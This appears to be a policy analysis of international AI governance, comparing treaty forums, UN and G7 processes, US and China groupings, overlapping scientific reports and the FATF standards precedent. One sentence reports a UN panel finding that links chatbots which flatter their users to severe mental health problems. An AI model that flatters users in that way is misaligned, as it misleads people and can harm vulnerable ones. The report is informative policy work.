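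A government commits itself to little by voting for a recommendation, though, and a majority cannot make the minority join a treaty. After talks on landmines under the same weapons convention produced only modest restrictions in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban outside it. They finished in about fourteen months, and 122 countries signed in December 1997. The treaty was broad, strict and quick to write, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A strict treaty on frontier AI negotiated this way could end up like the club of three in the second case above.

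### Members, voting rules and powerful states

The table compares how long different groups took, counting from the decision or announcement that started the work.

| Text | States involved | Time taken | Type of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China "joint guardrails" | 2 | No common text after more than six months of AI diplomacy | None yet |
| Hiroshima code | 7, plus the EU | 5 months | Voluntary code |
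| Bletchley Declaration | 28, plus the EU | 5 months | Declaration |
| WAICO founding agreement | 29 first signatories | 12 months | Treaty |
| Council of Europe convention | 57, plus the EU | 28 months | Treaty |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | 128 | 13 years to agree to draft them | Undecided |
| Resolution 79/325 | 193 | 11 months | Resolution |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | 193 | 2 years | Recommendation |
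| UN cybercrime convention | 193 | 5 years | Treaty |

Wider membership does not always make negotiations slower. The full UN membership finished resolution 79/325 in less than half the time that 57 states needed for the Council of Europe convention. The UN talks took just over five months from zero draft to adoption, about as long as the G7 spent on the Hiroshima code. But the tasks differed. The UN was settling how two advisory bodies would work, the G7 was writing instructions for developers, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty, which usually needs more legal drafting than either.

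The G7 provides the clearest evidence of a powerful state's influence, because its membership and consensus rule stayed the same between 2023 and 2026. The group finished the Hiroshima code quickly in 2023, when no member objected. In 2026 the United States blocked a joint statement on testing advanced models, and in their Evian text the leaders asked for little more than further discussion. Having few members with similar political systems was not enough to produce a precise text once the most important member was unwilling.

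The weapons convention's consensus rule lets a single state block a decision, which it might not be able to do elsewhere. The United States objected to the Scientific Panel's appointment but could not block it, because the General Assembly decided by vote. Under the convention's rule, the American objection would have stopped the Panel. A vote was enough because the Panel can summarise published research without American permission, but it would not have been enough to create inspectors with access to American laboratories.

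The effect of membership size alone is harder to isolate, because wider forums also have different hosts, subjects and voting rules. At the AI summits, the language about severe risks disappeared as the list of countries grew, but the hosts' priorities changed at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the summits which change mattered.

The Seoul summit offers a closer comparison because two groups met a day apart on the same subject and neither included China. Ministers from 27 countries described severe risks much more precisely than the leaders of ten countries did. Leaders' statements tend to be shorter and more general, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, the larger membership did not prevent precise wording.

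## One central body or several linked forums?

Between 15 June and 23 July 2026, seven large international meetings dealt with AI. The G7 met in Evian, and Washington hosted a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group. The Global Dialogue and two other UN events followed in Geneva, then an AI conference and an Asia-Pacific ministerial meeting in China. The three Geneva events overlapped on 7 July, so a country with a single official working on AI had to choose which to attend.

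Some people see the number of forums as a problem that a central body would solve, while others think several forums can govern a changing technology better than one. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for evidence in the history of other international agreements. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most trade rules, while hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment.

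### What one body could do better

Separate agreements can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, while governments were trying to cut such gases under the climate convention. The protocol's parties did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016. Agreements on open-weight AI models could conflict in a similar way. WAICO is supposed to support open-source software, but its most powerful member, China, might make a deal with the United States to restrict the most capable open models.

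A central body can also have more political influence. Cihon and colleagues describe how negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. The WTO's influence therefore extends beyond trade, though this is not obviously good for the environment.

Several forums also take more money and work than one, because each needs staff, and its members have to pay for travel and write reports. The forums also compete for the same few AI experts. Poor countries and civil society groups would gain most from having fewer meetings. According to the Global Network Initiative, Egriselda López, who co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, wants it to help keep fragmented AI governance from overwhelming developing countries.

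### What could go wrong with it

Large institutions are slow to build and slow to reach decisions. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts averaging 26%. Trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce cuts of 38% among 125 parties. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be especially difficult because a few states hold most of the technology and companies know far more about it than governments do.

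A central body may also fail to adapt when the problem changes, and lobbyists would have only one institution to win over. Governments might refuse to try again after a public failure, and a body that survived without achieving anything could block a better arrangement. The lobbying argument is the least convincing of these, since a rich company or government can afford to send people to every forum while its critics cannot.

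A founding agreement could reduce these risks by including expiry dates, regular renegotiation or separate modules that governments can add later. The Global Dialogue already has a form of expiry date, because its mandate covers only one more meeting. This protects governments from being stuck with a bad design, but also makes it hard to hire staff or plan beyond May 2027.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed body with a limited, coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but a bad one could be worse. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being. It has since grown, with the Hiroshima Process, the AI summits, the Global Dialogue and WAICO all beginning after they wrote.

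### Choosing the forum that suits

Political scientists call a loosely linked set of institutions with no overall hierarchy a regime complex. Robert Keohane and David Victor applied the idea to climate change in 2011. They thought that, compared with a single comprehensive regime, it let governments use different rules and members for different problems and adapt one part without renegotiating the rest. Brookings' *Should the UN govern global AI?* takes a similar view of AI, arguing that the UN has an essential role but should not displace other efforts, which should run in parallel towards a shared vision.

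The danger of having several forums is forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever forum is most likely to produce the result it wants. Rich countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted attempts at the UN's trade and development conference to address its role in trade, pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and later moved it to the WTO over the protests of developing countries. According to Cihon and colleagues, the United States has led most of the successful moves of this kind.

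In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, and the United States vetoed it in the G7 the following year. The panel's supporters continued the negotiations at the OECD, and the project became the Global Partnership on AI, which the United States joined in 2020.

France changed forums again in 2026. After the United States refused to join a G7 statement on testing advanced models, France issued the Paris Call, and American companies took part. Having several forums let France keep pursuing the idea, but changing forums did not give it any more force.

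Weaker states can also take an issue to another forum if they have enough votes. In November 2023 African countries won a General Assembly vote, 125 to 48, to begin work on a UN tax convention, although the OECD had been running the main tax negotiations. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) cite the tension between the UN and OECD tax processes as a warning in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They expect some participants in the G7's Hiroshima Process to see UN coordination of AI as competition.

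### Washington's forums and Beijing's

In summer 2026, the United States and China each put much of their effort into a group the other had not joined. Ten new partners joined Pax Silica in June. On 1 July, the State Department invited bids for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, according to Tanner and colleagues. The first planned project is a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. In mid-July, China hosted the signing of the WAICO agreement and then released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security.

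Several experts that Tanner and colleagues brought together in July feared that the two groups would further divide AI governance into two camps. They also doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer without a public plan. Many of its signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models, which the June shutdown had just shown to be unreliable.

Some governments take part in several groups rather than choosing one. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Costa Rica, which helped lead the UN negotiations on resolution 79/325, also joined Pax Silica in June, as did López's country, El Salvador. Belonging to several groups gives these countries a way to get chips from one and training or political influence from another.

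This works as long as the groups do not make incompatible demands. Tanner and colleagues' experts thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. Two efforts on testing already exist. The international network of AI institutes includes the United States but not China. At another of the Geneva events in July, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their methods of evaluating models. If the two efforts produced different tests, a Kazakh company might have to pay for both.

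Rival powers can still create a common institution. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) points out that a nuclear agency also looked politically impossible in 1953, when Washington and Moscow held most of the capability. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened four years later because both had decided that some view of each other's activities was better than secrecy. But the agency's early inspection powers were narrow, so creating it did not commit them to opening every laboratory.

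### Two scientific reports, one chair

Duplication looks most obvious in scientific assessment. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the AI summits, and also co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel's report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Agreement among governments at the AI summits | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
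| Authors | More than 100 experts led by Bengio | 40 members under Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Sponsors | Britain provides the secretariat; about 30 countries nominate advisers | The UN, with donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and a foundation |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways of managing them | Seven areas of non-military AI, including the economy, human rights and the environment |
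| Main audience | Governments at the summits | All UN members, through the Global Dialogue |

According to Tanner and colleagues' experts, the two reports both cover job disruption, biological risks, cyberattacks and deepfake harassment, and both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The UN Panel adds subjects on which many governments want help. Its preliminary report documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health problems, and the Panel has planned briefs on child safety and the environment.

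The reports therefore complement more than duplicate each other, mainly because the Panel cites the older report instead of repeating all its work. Bengio's double role probably makes this division easier, but it also means that agreement between the two reports only weakly confirms a finding. If the older report is wrong about how quickly a danger is growing, the Panel may repeat the mistake, and a government that wants an independent check would need a third source.

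Merging the Panel's report with the older summit report would save experts' time, but there would be no other report to rely on if the merged one ended. The United States voted against the Panel's appointment, and the Panel depends on a few donors. If either problem ended the Panel's work, the summit report could continue. If Britain stopped paying for the summit report, the Panel's could continue.

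A scientific report can also influence countries on both sides of the rivalry. Although no treaty required China to adopt the safety report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk), experts cited by Tanner and colleagues noted that these categories appear in Chinese AI law and now shape how officials there track problems.

### The attempts at linking

Before the Geneva meeting, Rein Tammsaar, the Dialogue's other co-chair, called the global AI landscape "very fragmented" and said that only the UN had the reach to bring the many discussions together (Okonji, 2026, *UN, ITU Plan Global Dialogue to Address AI-influenced Social, Economic Realities*). He and other officials wanted the Dialogue to complement existing initiatives, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. They did not propose a central regulator.

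In the "Dialogue of Dialogues" session, Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, said the UN could be "a reference point and a gathering" for the G7, the G20 and the summits, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted governance systems that work together, saying that neither companies nor governments can navigate a patchwork of rules. Namibia's technology minister, Emma Theofelus, hoped that by May 2027 countries would have a shared but flexible framework they could adapt into national law.

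The session discussed linking forums, but none of its three keynote speakers or four panellists represented the G7, the OECD, WAICO or the next AI summit. The next co-chairs could fix this by inviting a representative of each to explain which of its definitions and tests others can use.

The UN also has trouble coordinating its own bodies, so putting work under one organisation evidently does not guarantee that its parts cooperate. At the same meeting, a UNESCO official presented a survey that found 623 initiatives to build countries' AI capacity, spread over 66 UN bodies. Only 87 involved more than one body.

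For many purposes, more modest links may be enough, such as the shared terms and compatible incident reports that Costa Rica has proposed. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker in Geneva wanted countries to be able to introduce such measures at a pace their institutions can manage. Chatham House describes "translation keys" between regulatory systems. With these, a small developer in Nairobi could use one set of test records to show regulators in Brazil and the EU that it complies with their different rules, instead of paying for certification twice.

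Researchers at New York University want governments to do most of this work between the Dialogue's annual meetings. Camelli and de Mooij propose a 24-month process:

1. For six months, governments identify gaps, map existing initiatives and agree on an outline.
2. For the next year, they hold discussions based mainly on the Scientific Panel's work, while experts and other groups contribute to drafts.
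3. In the last six months, they negotiate a "roadmap" and send it to the General Assembly.

The roadmap would have six non-binding annexes. One would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and another would compare three ways of coordinating the forums: a council, a mechanism among UN agencies, and an observatory.

This is a sensible use of the time, but six annexes is a lot for a forum whose first meeting produced four very general points of agreement. In November the university's Center on International Cooperation again suggested using the Panel's findings to guide the consultations. If the co-chairs chose only one subject, a common format for incident reports would be more realistic than the full roadmap.

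### When a small group drafts and everyone endorses

Camelli and de Mooij would leave technical standards to the bodies that already write them and use the UN to give these standards a common political framework. A small group of experts could draft a standard without all 193 UN delegations taking part, and the General Assembly could endorse the result.

Governments have done this with rules against money laundering. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force, which published 40 recommendations the following year on matters such as how banks should check their customers' identities. In 2005 the Security Council strongly urged all UN members to implement the task force's standards, and a year later the General Assembly encouraged them to do so. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to the standards, most of them through regional groups.

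Endorsement was only part of the reason countries followed the recommendations, which are not a treaty. Ignoring them is also expensive. Assessors from other countries examine each country's laws and how well they work, then publish the results. The task force places countries with serious weaknesses on a public list, and foreign banks may respond by checking customers from those countries more closely or refusing their business. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital flowing into a country fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after it was listed.

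The precedent also has two drawbacks. Most countries had no part in writing the original recommendations, and many have found it easier to pass the required laws than to catch money launderers.

For AI, the network of institutes could draft a standard for recording safety tests, since it has already published guidance on evaluation. China and India would need a way to contribute before the draft was finished, or the Chinese testing initiative might produce a rival standard. The second Dialogue could then recommend the network's standard in its "common understandings".

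The penalty is harder to copy. The task force's list works because countries need access to the main financial centres, whose governments supported the rules. Access to advanced chips and models could play the same role in AI, but the United States controls most of it, so the threat of losing it would have little effect on American developers. A standard for test records or incident reports could spread without a penalty, because companies and regulators would save money by using it.
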